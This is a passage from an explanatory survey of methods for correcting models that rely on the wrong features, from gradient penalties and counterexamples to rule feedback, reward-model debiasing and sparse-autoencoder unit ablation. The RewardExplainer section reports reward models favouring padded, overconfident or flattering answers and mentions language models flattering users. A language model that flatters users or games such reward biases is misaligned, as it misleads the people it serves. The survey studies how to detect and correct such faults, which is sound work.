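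The researchers used the penalty on networks that detected a leaf disease in sugar beet. Each picture showed a disc of leaf on agar, a nutrient gel. Some were ordinary colour images, while others were hyperspectral, recording many more wavelengths. The hyperspectral network was 99% accurate, which seemed suspiciously high for such a difficult task. Heat maps showed that it recognised diseased samples by the agar, which reflected light differently under healthy and infected leaves. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a proper reason for a diagnosis, so the researchers marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant and retrained.

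No test pictures without the fault were available, so the researchers replaced the background of the test pictures with a uniform average, taken either from the background areas or from whole training pictures. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 50.

| Test pictures | No correction | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99 | 95 |
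| Hyperspectral, average of the background areas | 81 | 87 |
| Hyperspectral, average of whole pictures | 50 | 82 |
| Colour, original background | 89 | 87 |

The corrected hyperspectral network relied on the leaf and often on the disease spots. Its accuracy on the original pictures fell by four points, but part of its earlier accuracy had come from the agar. The colour network kept using the background at every penalty setting the researchers tried. Much of the useful evidence in the leaf lay at wavelengths that colour images don't record, so this network had less valid evidence to use instead, and a penalty can't add information that is missing from the data.

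Accuracy also fell, from 78% to 73%, when Schramowski and colleagues used input gradients to stop a network from recognising horses by a source tag. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports lower accuracy with the penalty than without it.

### Penalising groups of features

Sometimes the fault lies in how features combine. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalise an explanation called contextual decomposition, which can score a group of features as a whole. It splits the output of each layer into a part β that comes from the chosen group and a part γ that comes from everything else, and carries both parts forward to the final output. The training loss is

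L = cross-entropy + λ · Σ | β(group) − target |,

where the user sets the target. A target of zero tells the network to ignore the group.

In one experiment, each digit had its own colour in the training images, and the test images had inverted colours. A single pixel carries only colour, while a group of pixels can also carry shape, so the researchers penalised the contributions of single pixels. This raised test accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, which is poor but well above the 10% expected from guessing. With the input-gradient penalty, accuracy stayed at 0.2%. On the digits with grey squares, where the bad feature occupies a separate area, the single-pixel penalty reached 97.2% and the input-gradient penalty 99.0%.

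A more realistic test used photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancers did. Software located the patches by their colour, so nobody had to mark them by hand. On test images without patches, the penalty raised the area under the curve (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) from 0.87 to 0.89. Leaving the photographs with patches out of the training data gave 0.88, so the penalty did only slightly better than this much simpler remedy. The input-gradient penalty lowered the score to 0.75, but memory limits had forced the researchers to use small batches and prevented a wide search for good settings.

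The target can also push a model to use a feature more. On data about whether defendants reoffended, Rieger and colleagues trained the network to rely more on race and its interactions with other features. Among people who didn't reoffend, the share wrongly classed as high-risk fell from 47% to 39% for black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants. When race was removed from the model's inputs, the shares were 44% and 23%. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

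Gradient penalties are computationally demanding mainly because training has to compute the gradient of a gradient, which more than doubles the memory needed. Contextual decomposition avoids this because it takes place during the ordinary forward pass. However, each type of layer needs its own decomposition rule, and *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* warns that this may prevent its use on some networks, such as those based on attention.

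### Rewarding the use of marked regions

People can often point to the right evidence more easily than they can list everything irrelevant. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) train visual question answering networks, which answer questions about photographs, to rely on the regions that people found important. Such networks often guess from the question alone, for instance answering "yellow" to any question about the colour of bananas.

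The marks, which covered about 6% of the data, came from an earlier study in which people sharpened parts of a blurred picture until they could answer the question. HINT uses these marks to give each region a human importance score. It also gives each region a network importance score, which is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. For each pair of regions whose order differs between the two scores, HINT adds the difference between their network scores to the loss. Because only the order matters, nobody has to specify how large a gradient should be.

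Selvaraju and colleagues mainly tested HINT on VQA-CP, a data set whose most common answers differ between training and testing. For example, the usual answer to "What sport…?" might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test. HINT raised accuracy from 39.49% to 46.73%. Applying the same ranking loss to the network's attention did not improve accuracy (39.37%). They suggest this is because later layers may not use what the attention selects. In their network, the rank correlation with occlusion was 0.10 for attention and 0.48 for gradients.

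### Random regions work as well

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether the human marks caused the gain. They retrained HINT and a similar method, SCR, with the importance scores reversed, so that the networks learned to rely on irrelevant regions, and again with random scores. The table gives test accuracy on VQA-CP in per cent.

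| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Important to people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between the marked, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant. The researchers argue that the extra loss works as regularisation, making the network fit the training answers less closely. This helps on VQA-CP because the common training answers are misleading in the test. HINT lowered training accuracy from 84.0% to 73.9%. When the researchers fine-tuned only on examples with marks, it also lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% on a version of the data with similar answers in training and testing.

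To check this explanation, they replaced the marks with a term that pushes the scores of all answers, including the correct one, towards zero. With this term applied to a fixed 1% of the data, accuracy reached 48.9%. The human marks had some effect on which regions the networks used, but even with them, the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only 30% of HINT's correct answers.

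This is a serious objection to any claim that better accuracy shows a model has learned the right reasons. Ross and colleagues had themselves noted that penalising the gradients of all features can improve generalisation. Random sentences had also helped in the film-review experiments.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, reply that marks can help if the training loss makes fuller use of them. Their method combines four aims. The network should answer correctly from the marked regions alone, be uncertain when it sees only the unmarked ones, give the unmarked ones little importance, and rank regions as people do. They included random marks as a control and tested on questions with a changed distribution of answers:

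| Data set | No marks | Correct marks | Random marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | 36.8 | 43.8 | 33.3 |
| GQA | 31.8 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| VQA-HAT | 28.8 | 31.2 | 27.5 |

Random marks lowered accuracy on all three, so the improvement depended on the content of the marks. The improvement was largest on CLEVR-XAI, which has computer-generated scenes with exact masks. Only the VQA-HAT marks came from watching people answer questions. The older methods, including HINT, usually did no better than networks trained without marks. These results support the earlier criticism of those methods but show that it doesn't apply to every use of marks.

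Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, add that the image features given to these networks often lack the information the marks refer to, so a network can't learn to rely on a marked object if its input doesn't represent it. They found that the methods could be much more effective when the evaluation corrected for this.

### Practical limits

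All the penalties here need a differentiable model and access to the training loss, so they can't correct a model that users can only query.

Developers also have to set the strength of the penalty, λ₁. They usually choose such settings by accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same bad feature, a weak penalty will score better. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ so that the weighted penalty is about as large as the cross-entropy. For the two toy posts, the cross-entropies add up to 1.36 and the unweighted penalties to 4.13, so λ₁ would be about 0.33. In Ross and colleagues' experiments, setting λ₁ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much stronger penalty reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

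A better explanation doesn't guarantee a better model. Viviano and colleagues trained networks to count crosses in pictures where a small box also revealed the answer. When the researchers scrambled everything except the crosses during training, the networks did well on test pictures with the box in the misleading position, but their explanations still highlighted the box. On medical images, penalties and related methods improved accuracy on data from a different distribution, but the networks with the most accurate explanations did not consistently generalise best.

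A model can use a feature even if its gradient with respect to that feature is zero at every training example. Suppose a network computes the contribution of "host" to the score as 2.0 · (3*h*² − 2*h*³) instead of 2.0 · *h*, where *h* is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. Both formulas give 0 when the word is absent and 2.0 when it is present, so every prediction stays the same. But the gradient of the new formula is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero for every post. Occlusion would still show that the mail server caused the mistake on post A.

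*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for continuous features, using Gaussian processes, a flexible type of statistical model. Even if the prediction's slope with respect to the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, the prediction can still change with that feature elsewhere. Making the whole model smoother reduces this change, but it can also prevent the model from fitting the relevant features well. In the paper's experiment with a small neural network, the gradient penalty worked across the whole input range only with strong weight decay.

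Heo and colleagues propose changing the marked features during training and requiring the model to keep giving the right label. The changes can be random or chosen by a search for those that do the most harm. This tests the model on inputs away from the original examples, where the gradient penalty has no direct effect, but it becomes difficult when there are many irrelevant features. They analyse a linear model with *D* irrelevant features that all equal the target and one proper feature that measures it with noise of variance 1/*K*. After training with random changes, the proper feature has a weight of *K*/(*D* + *K*). If *K* is 10, the weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature but only 0.10 with 90. Combining the changes with the gradient penalty worked best, reducing the error rate by 20% to 90% compared with the best earlier method.

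## Correcting any model by changing its training data

Ribeiro and colleagues asked how users could give any kind of model stronger feedback than deleting features. In the most general approach so far, developers add training examples that express the user's feedback and train the same kind of model again. This can correct models that a gradient penalty can't, such as random forests.

### CAIPI

Teso and Kersting developed the best-known method of this kind. They named it CAIPI after the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes, because it uses LIME for its explanations. It works as follows:

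1. Train the model on the labelled examples.
2. Choose an unlabelled example, typically one the model is uncertain about.
3. Show the user the example, the predicted label and an explanation.
4. If the label is wrong, ask for the right one. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, ask the user to mark the features that shouldn't count.
5. For each marked feature, make *c* copies of the example, changing that feature and keeping the label. These are the counterexamples.
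6. Add the example and its copies to the training set, retrain, and return to step 2.

The developers choose *c* for each application. If *c* is 5, a user who marks three words adds 15 counterexamples.

In the copied example, a marked feature can take a random value, a fixed alternative, or the value it has in another training example of the same class. The copy's label must still be correct after the change. In a sudoku classifier, for instance, the new numbers have to be consistent with the predicted label.

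Teso and Kersting explain the effect with a support vector machine. If two copies of an example differ only in the irrelevant feature and both lie exactly on the margin, they have the same score, so the weight of that feature must be zero. Other models have no such guarantee, but they also have to give the same label to examples that differ only in that feature.

### Why the replacement value matters

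Post B contains "puck" and "host", and the toy classifier labels it correctly mainly because of "host", which comes from the mail server. If a user marks "host" as irrelevant, CAIPI can make only one copy that differs from the original, the one without "host", because a word is either present or absent.

That copy has no direct effect on the weight of "host", because logistic regression changes only the weights of features present in the example. A baseball post with "host" inserted does change that weight. The table shows one training step of size 1 for each new example.

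| New example | Label | P(hockey) | Change in host weight | Change in weight of the sporting word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post B without host | hockey | 0.731 | 0 | +0.269 |
| Baseball post containing "inning", with host inserted | baseball | 0.731 | −0.731 | −0.731 |

The copy of post B still helps indirectly. Once "puck" has a weight of 1.269, post B itself raises the weight of "host" by only 0.037 per step instead of 0.047, and a penalty on large weights can then reduce the weight of "host". But the baseball post, which has the same features as post A, corrects the fault at once. Developers can use counterexamples to add as many of these rare posts as they want.

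CAIPI's basic procedure would not produce the baseball post, because it copies only the example the user is looking at. To produce it, the system would have to apply the user's objection to other posts as well. Taking values from the same class would be worse. If 80% of the hockey posts came through the server, four out of five copies of post B would keep "host" and reinforce the fault.

### How well CAIPI works

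The clearest test used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Teso and Kersting put a 4 × 4 patch in a random corner of every picture, which worked like the grey squares Ross and colleagues had added to handwritten digits. A simple neural network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one counterexample per training picture, with the patch randomised, raised accuracy to 82%. With more counterexamples per picture, accuracy exceeded the 85% that the input-gradient penalty achieved.

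This method works better with pixels than with words. Pixels have many possible values, so a randomised patch can include shades associated with other classes. The method needs more storage, since adding five counterexamples per picture makes the training set six times as large.

CAIPI can be used with any model, but it corrects some models better than others. Teso and Kersting also tested it on the coloured images in which two rules both predict the label, simulating a user who wanted the model to follow one of them. Corrections hardly changed an ordinary support vector machine, because it could fit the counterexamples while still using both rules. A version that pushes most weights to zero relied more on the rule about the three top-middle pixels without feedback, but corrections moved it clearly towards the corner rule.

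On the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the corrections consistently improved the explanations of a logistic regression. However, this test used a variant of the contrast examples that Zaidan and colleagues introduced, not label-preserving copies, so it provides little evidence about how ordinary counterexamples work on text.

In all of these experiments, the corrections came from known answers, not from people, and were always complete and right. Teso and Kersting suggest giving counterexamples less weight when the user may be mistaken. They also suggest withholding explanations for the first few rounds, when the model has learned so little that its explanations could confuse people.

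Simulated feedback remains common. In their 2026 experiments on classifying gender in photographs, Satriani and colleagues took the irrelevant regions from existing masks and created the counterexamples by transforming the images. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses a method called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which generates counterexamples tailored to the current model and uses them both to find the fault and to correct it, without attribution maps. Teso and Kersting made a similar proposal in 2018, to add only the counterexamples that would affect the current model.

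### Setting an attribution to any value

CAIPI lets a user say that a feature should have no effect, but not that it should have a smaller or opposite effect. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions*, let the user set an attribution to any value.

Their method starts from occlusion, but sets the feature to a baseline, a reference value such as its average, instead of zero. Suppose that the right output for *x* is *y* and the user says that the attribution of feature *i* should be R*. A corrected model must satisfy two conditions:

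f(x) = y  and  f(x) − f(x with feature *i* at its baseline) = R*.

Substituting the first into the second gives

f(x with feature *i* at its baseline) = y − R*.

This is an ordinary training example. Its input is a copy of *x* with feature *i* at its baseline, and its target is y − R*. If R* is zero, the target is *y*, which makes the example a CAIPI counterexample.

Suppose a model predicts house prices and has a baseline floor area of 100 square metres. A house of 120 square metres sold for 360,000 euros, and an expert says the extra 20 square metres account for 40,000 of that. The developers add a copy of the house with 100 square metres and a price of 320,000. With CAIPI, they could only add the smaller house at the full 360,000, which would train the model to ignore floor area.

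For a linear model, one such correction is enough to fix a weight. If the model fits both the original and the new example, then

y = w_i · x_i + (all other terms)
y − R* = w_i · b_i + (all other terms),

where b_i is the baseline. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

R* = w_i · (x_i − b_i).

For the house, 40,000 = w · 20, so the weight is 2,000 euros per square metre. One example with the right attribution for every feature therefore determines the whole linear model, provided that no feature is at its baseline. If a feature is at its baseline, the copy is identical to the original and adds no information.

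The two new posts in the toy example also follow from the choice of baseline for "host". If the baseline is the word's absence, an attribution of zero on post B produces the copy without the word. If the baseline is its presence, an attribution of zero on a baseball post produces the copy with "host" inserted, which is the more effective correction.

### Shapley values and class labels

Michiels and colleagues also tried their method with Shapley values, a popular kind of attribution that averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added to the input. These values don't determine which examples to add, because *M* features have 2^M combinations of actual and baseline values, each with an unknown output, while the user's attributions and the right output provide only *M* + 1 equations. With four features, there are 16 unknown outputs and five equations.

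To fill the gap, they assume that a feature has the same effect whichever other features are present. The target for a copy with several features set to their baselines is then *y* minus the sum of those features' attributions. This can produce wrong examples even if the user's attributions are right.

Occlusion and Shapley values can differ, as in the sentence "This is not bad." Suppose the right sentiment score is +1 when "not" and "bad" are both present, −1 with only "bad", and 0 with only "not" or with neither. The occlusion values are then 2 for "not" and 1 for "bad", while the Shapley values are 1 and 0.

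| Words present | Right score | Target from occlusion values | Target from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| bad | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| not | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The occlusion values give the right targets, so a flexible model can learn both that "bad" is negative and that "not" reverses it. The Shapley values lead to two wrong targets.

In classification, a user can in practice say only whether a feature changes the answer, not by how much. Most classifiers learn from labels of 0 or 1 rather than targets such as 0.8, so the method rounds each target to the nearer label. In post B, which has a label of 1, an attribution of 0.4 for "host" gives a target of 0.6. This rounds to 1, so the correction has the same effect as an attribution of zero.

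### Results with simulated experts and with the Titanic

In most of their experiments, Michiels and colleagues used a known model to supply both the correct answers and the correct attributions. With a linear model of five features, a single fully corrected example reduced the test error to zero. CAIPI's error grew without limit, but the comparison was unfair because the simulated user called the least important feature irrelevant even though it had some effect. This repeatedly pushed a correct non-zero weight towards zero.

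A more realistic test used house prices in Boston. The researchers trained a boosted forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on all the data and treated its predictions and explanations as correct. They then used those predictions and explanations to teach a second forest with the same settings, five houses at a time. Corrected occlusion values more than doubled sample efficiency compared with CAIPI, which did worse than learning from the prices alone. Corrected Shapley values also did better than learning from the prices alone but worse than occlusion values, as expected from the wrong targets in the table.

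Only one experiment used human knowledge. The task was to predict which passengers survived the *Titanic* from their class, sex, age and number of siblings or spouses aboard. The researchers didn't claim any expertise, but they knew the phrase "women and children first" and wrote a procedure to turn it into attributions. The baseline passenger was a man of 28 in second class, travelling without siblings or a spouse. If a woman survived, for example, an attribution of 1 for her sex would add to the training data a man with otherwise identical details who died.

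Averaged over 20 runs, with ten passengers corrected per round, the approximate attributions gave higher accuracy than both ordinary labelling and CAIPI. CAIPI was at a disadvantage because none of the four features is completely irrelevant. The result shows that rough knowledge can help, but not that an expert could correct passengers one by one, because the procedure set all the attributions automatically.

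### Feedback as rules

A procedure like that is close to a rule, and people can also edit rules directly. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2022) uses the running example of a bank whose model approves loans to people over 30 with an income above 50,000 and a master's degree. The bank then lowers the age limit to 26. Its old data still contain refusals of people aged 27 to 30, so retraining on those data would preserve the old policy.

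Their system, Overlay, explains the model with if-then rules and lets the user change them. When an application falls between the old rule and the new one, the system alters the input and runs the model again, without retraining it. For instance, it would resubmit a 28-year-old applicant as a 31-year-old. Under a "soft constraint", the system accepts the model's second answer, so the bank can still refuse the applicant for other reasons. A "hard constraint" makes the system use the outcome of the user's rule instead.

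Daly and colleagues simulated the user's edits with rules learned from the complete data, including the examples later used for testing, so the simulated user knew more than a real one would. They tested Overlay with logistic regression on four data sets. Soft constraints improved accuracy between retrainings and usually did better than hard ones, except on tic-tac-toe, where simple rules describe the right answers completely. Soft constraints also failed when the model had been trained on only 2% of the data, because changing an input doesn't help if the model's answer to the new input is wrong too. Ordinary active learning soon overtook them, but hard constraints did better than active learning.

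Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *FROTE*, turn rules into training data instead. A rule has conditions and a class, such as "if age is over 26, income is above 50,000 and education is a master's degree, approve". If the developers allow it, the method first relabels the existing examples that the rule covers. It then repeats these steps:

1. Select some existing examples that meet the rule's conditions. If fewer than six do, drop as few conditions as possible until enough examples qualify.
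2. Pair each example with one of its five nearest neighbours and create a new example between them. For a numerical feature, the new value is x + ω · (x′ − x), where x′ is the neighbour's value and ω is a random number between 0 and 1. For a category, it is the commonest value among the neighbours.
3. Adjust the new example if necessary so that it meets all the original conditions, and give it the rule's class.
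4. Retrain the model with the new examples. Keep them only if they improve a combined score for following the rules and for accuracy on examples that no rule covers.

If ω is 0.5, an applicant aged 27 with an income of 60,000 and one aged 29 with an income of 70,000 produce an approved applicant aged 28 with an income of 65,000. The procedure stops after 200 rounds or when there are half as many new examples as original ones.

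Alkan and colleagues used random forests, logistic regression and a boosted-tree method on eight data sets. They simulated feedback by extracting rules from a model and altering them, for example by reversing a comparison. The test counted these rules as right for the examples they covered, so the results measure how well the models followed the rules, not whether the rules were sensible.

The table shows how the combined score for random forests changed on the three data sets used to compare the methods. Each run used three rules.

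| Data set | Overlay, soft | Overlay, hard | FROTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | +0.001 | −0.215 | +0.041 |
| Mushrooms | +0.001 | −0.153 | +0.009 |
| Adult (census records) | +0.114 | −0.121 | +0.036 |

FROTE did better than soft constraints on the first two data sets but worse on the third, although Alkan and colleagues describe it as better throughout. Hard constraints followed the rules more closely than soft ones but greatly reduced accuracy elsewhere.

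Rules come closer than CAIPI to what the 2016 paper called for. The feature label "goalie means hockey" is a rule with one condition, and "if a sentence contains both 'not' and 'bad', it is positive" is a rule with two. FROTE can add either to any classifier that learns from a table of features. It wasn't tested on text, though, and mixing the words of two neighbouring documents would rarely produce a natural document. Like feature labels, these rules can't express that the model should ignore "host", so that correction still requires counterexamples.

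Two experts may write rules that give the same applicant different answers. Alkan and colleagues suggest excluding the overlap from both rules, assigning it a mixture of the two answers, or asking the experts to agree. A rule can also be wrong. They tested mistaken rules on the mushroom data with a logistic regression. Agreement with the true labels rose by 0.249 when only 80% of the generated examples were labelled according to the rule and by 0.173 when all of them were, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

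### Feedback as sentences

Many objections to a model can't be expressed in terms of a table of features. For example, a reader of a language model's answers may feel that the reward model used to score them rates long or confident-sounding answers too highly. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts such tendencies into words, tests them, and writes training data to correct them.

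Given a question and two answers, the system proposes "mechanisms", short descriptions of what the reward model may be rewarding. It tests each one by having a language model add the described behaviour to the lower-scored answer and remove it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible. If the reward model does reward that behaviour, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall.

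For a question about why cattle can fly, the proposed mechanism was that the better answer responds directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.297 to 3.031, and removing the direct response from the better answer lowered its score from 7.062 to 5.750. Another case reveals a fault in the reward model, which preferred a wrong answer with worked steps to a wrong answer without any. The equation was 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1, and the answers were v = 24 with steps and v = 4 without. Removing the steps lowered the preferred answer's score by 3.586.

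He and colleagues used these tests to train the explainer. They first fine-tuned a language model on 4,825 pairs of answers with mechanisms written by GPT-4o, then had it generate mechanisms for another 4,000 pairs. They then trained it further, favouring mechanisms that passed the tests in both directions over those that didn't.

On 300 new pairs, between 38% and 48% of the mechanisms passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer. When GPT-4o was asked for mechanisms directly, 35% to 38% passed. The improvement is modest, because any change in the right direction counted as a pass, so a quarter of the mechanisms would pass both tests if each rewrite moved the score up or down at random.

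To correct a reward model, the researchers first looked for mechanisms that passed both tests on pairs where the model disagreed with people's preferences. For one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, they ended up with six suspected biases:

- padding an answer with extra words
- using polished, prestigious language
- repeating the user's details back to them
- adding uses or topics nobody asked about
- sounding more decisive than the evidence warrants
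- adding precise statements of uncertainty to seem credible

They then took pairs in which people had preferred one answer and inserted a bias into the rejected one. They kept the label the same, so the reward model learned that the biased answer was still worse. Inserting "host" into a baseball post works on the same principle. A second check discarded pairs in which the preferred answer was no longer clearly better, the rewritten answer lacked the bias, or the preferred answer already contained it. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 of about 3,000 candidates remained. The researchers mixed the corrective pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones to preserve the model's general ability.

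People contributed only the original preference labels:

| Step | Carried out by |
|---|---|
| Choosing the better answer in the original data | people |
| Proposing mechanisms | the trained explainer |
| Rewriting answers to test the mechanisms | GPT-5.4-mini or GPT-5-mini |
| Combining the mechanisms and deciding which are biases | GPT-5.5 |
| Writing the corrective answers | GPT-4o |
| Checking the corrective answers | GPT-4o, in a separate call |

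The next table compares the original reward models with versions trained on the corrective mixture and versions trained on the same amount of ordinary preference data. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench tests general ability.

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | none | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
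| | ordinary data | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | corrective mixture | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | none | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | ordinary data | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | corrective mixture | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | none | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | ordinary data | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | corrective mixture | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

Ordinary data alone produced more than half of each gain on RewardHackBench. The corrective pairs helped more on JudgeBiasBench, where they added about five points for FsfairX and four for RM-Mistral beyond the gain from ordinary data. For the Skywork model, which started out better, they added less than half a point on either test.

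A user, instead of GPT-5.5, could read the list of mechanisms and choose which ones the reward model should stop rewarding. The user could also add a new mechanism, which the system could test before generating any data. This feedback would be much richer than striking out words, and it would require only the model's scores and the ability to retrain the model. He and colleagues didn't test either possibility with people.

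### What remains hard

Changing one feature can create an input that could never occur. For example, a copy of a patient's record with only the sex changed may describe a pregnant man. A model may learn to handle such copies correctly without changing its behaviour on real inputs. FROTE reduces the problem by creating examples that lie between real ones, and RewardExplainer reduces it by locating the relevant phrases before rewriting them. In a trial on 50 pairs, a language model rated the quality of RewardExplainer's rewrites 9.3 out of 10 when the task was to remove a behaviour, compared with 8.0 for rewrites made without first locating the phrases.

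The number of examples grows with the number of bad features, and removing those features one at a time can raise the weights of the ones that remain. For example, suppose "host" and its proxy "relay" each have a weight of 1.0. A copy of post B without "host" still contains "relay", so a training step on it raises the weight of "relay" by 0.119. A copy without "relay" does the same for "host". Removing both words from the same copy raises only the weight of "puck", but the user has to find both words first.

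The number of examples needed for a correction also depends on the model. After relabelling, FROTE needed new examples equal to about 1% of the data or less for random forests, but between 1% and 36% for logistic regression. A linear model has to move its whole boundary to change its predictions in one region, while a forest can add a split there.

Retraining a small classifier takes little computation, so CAIPI can retrain after every answer from the user, and FROTE can do so up to 200 times for one set of rules. Retraining that often would not be practical for a large language model. To limit the computation, He and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, on 1,056 to 1,622 pairs per reward model. Overlay avoids retraining, but its corrections accumulate outside the model, and Alkan and colleagues warn that a long list of them becomes hard to maintain and slows predictions.

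It is also unclear how well people can state attributions as numbers. Teso and colleagues note that experts find it difficult to give probabilities for rules, and a Shapley value, which averages over many combinations of features, is even harder to judge. An occlusion value is easier because people can estimate it by answering a concrete question, such as what this house would have sold for if it had been 20 square metres smaller. But anyone who answers this has in effect labelled another house, and Michiels and colleagues leave open whether correcting attributions takes less time than labelling more real examples.

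## Choosing which concepts a language model may learn or use

Some faults are hard to describe as words or pixels. A classifier of short biographies may rely on gender, which shows up in pronouns, first names and the names of organisations, so deleting "she" leaves many other clues. A language model can flatter its users without using any particular words. RewardExplainer described such faults in sentences. Other methods look for the concept inside the network, where many different words can produce a similar pattern of activations. A person can then judge the pattern once instead of judging every word.

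### Finding units that people can name

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers, its activations. Each position in the list is a neuron. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few active units, chosen from a much larger number. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activations *x* as

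x = Σ_i f_i(x) · v_i + b + ε(x),

where v_i is a fixed direction for unit *i*, f_i(x) is how active that unit is, b is a constant and ε(x) is the part the autoencoder fails to capture. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the f_i, which keeps most units at zero for any one token. Their autoencoders had 64 times as many units as the layer had neurons, and left 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

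A small example shows why the units are more useful than the neurons. Suppose a network has only two neurons but represents three concepts as directions: hockey as (1, 0), baseball as (0, 1) and the mail server as (0.8, 0.6). A classifier subtracts the second neuron's value from three times the first's, and a positive score means hockey. Posts A and B both came through the mail server.

| | Post A (baseball) | Post B (hockey) |
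|---|---|---|
| Activations | (0.8, 1.6) | (1.8, 0.6) |
| Score | 0.8 (wrong) | 4.8 |
| Score with the first neuron off | −1.6 | −0.6 (wrong) |
| Score with the second neuron off | 2.4 (wrong) | 5.4 |
| Score with the server's unit off | −1.0 | 3.0 |

Switching off either neuron leaves one post misclassified, because each neuron carries information about both a sport and the server. If an autoencoder has found the three directions, a user can switch off only the one for the server.

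### SHIFT

Marks and colleagues used such units to correct a classifier, in a procedure they call SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. The procedure has four steps:

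1. Find the units that most affect the classifier's predictions.
2. Show each unit to a person, who decides whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant units to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the original data.

The first step applies occlusion inside the network by measuring how much the log-probability of the correct label changes when a unit is set to zero. Running the model again for every unit would take too long, so the researchers estimated each effect from gradients averaged over ten points between the unit's actual value and zero.

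This gave 67 units. To interpret each one, the researchers read the texts that activated it most strongly and looked at which tokens became more or less likely when the unit was turned off. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including units that promoted words associated with women in women's biographies. These judgments required no additional labelled biographies.

They tested the resulting classifier on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column in the table shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the one of these four with the lowest accuracy.

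| Method | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 units chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

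Concept bottleneck probing, an earlier method, lets a classifier see only how closely a text matches a list of named concepts. For the two rows with gender labels, the researchers used the balanced set to find the neurons or units that contributed most to predicting gender. A user with only the original data could not do this. Human judgment did as well as selection with gender labels on profession and better on the worst group. The researchers also planned to judge neurons by hand, but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

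Further training on the original data did not restore the reliance on gender, even though gender still predicted every label. The researchers had switched off 55 units at once, which probably left few good proxies for gender.

The researchers were the judges, and they knew that gender was the fault to look for. They also did not test deleting gendered words from the biographies as a comparison, so the size of the advantage over simpler feedback is unknown.

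### How well autoencoders separate concepts

SHIFT can remove gender without harming the rest of the classifier only if the autoencoder has separate units for gender. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned the procedure into an automatic test of whether an autoencoder separates concepts in this way. They replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared its ratings with 60 of their own. After they adjusted the instructions to improve agreement, Cohen's kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Claude often missed that a unit was related to a concept.

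The judge turned out to matter little for comparing autoencoders, since scores with and without it had a correlation of 0.81. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for autoencoders, therefore leave it out. They train a second classifier to predict the spurious property, such as gender, and use it to choose the units to set to zero, usually 20 of them. The score is

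S = (A_ablated − A_original) / (A_balanced − A_original),

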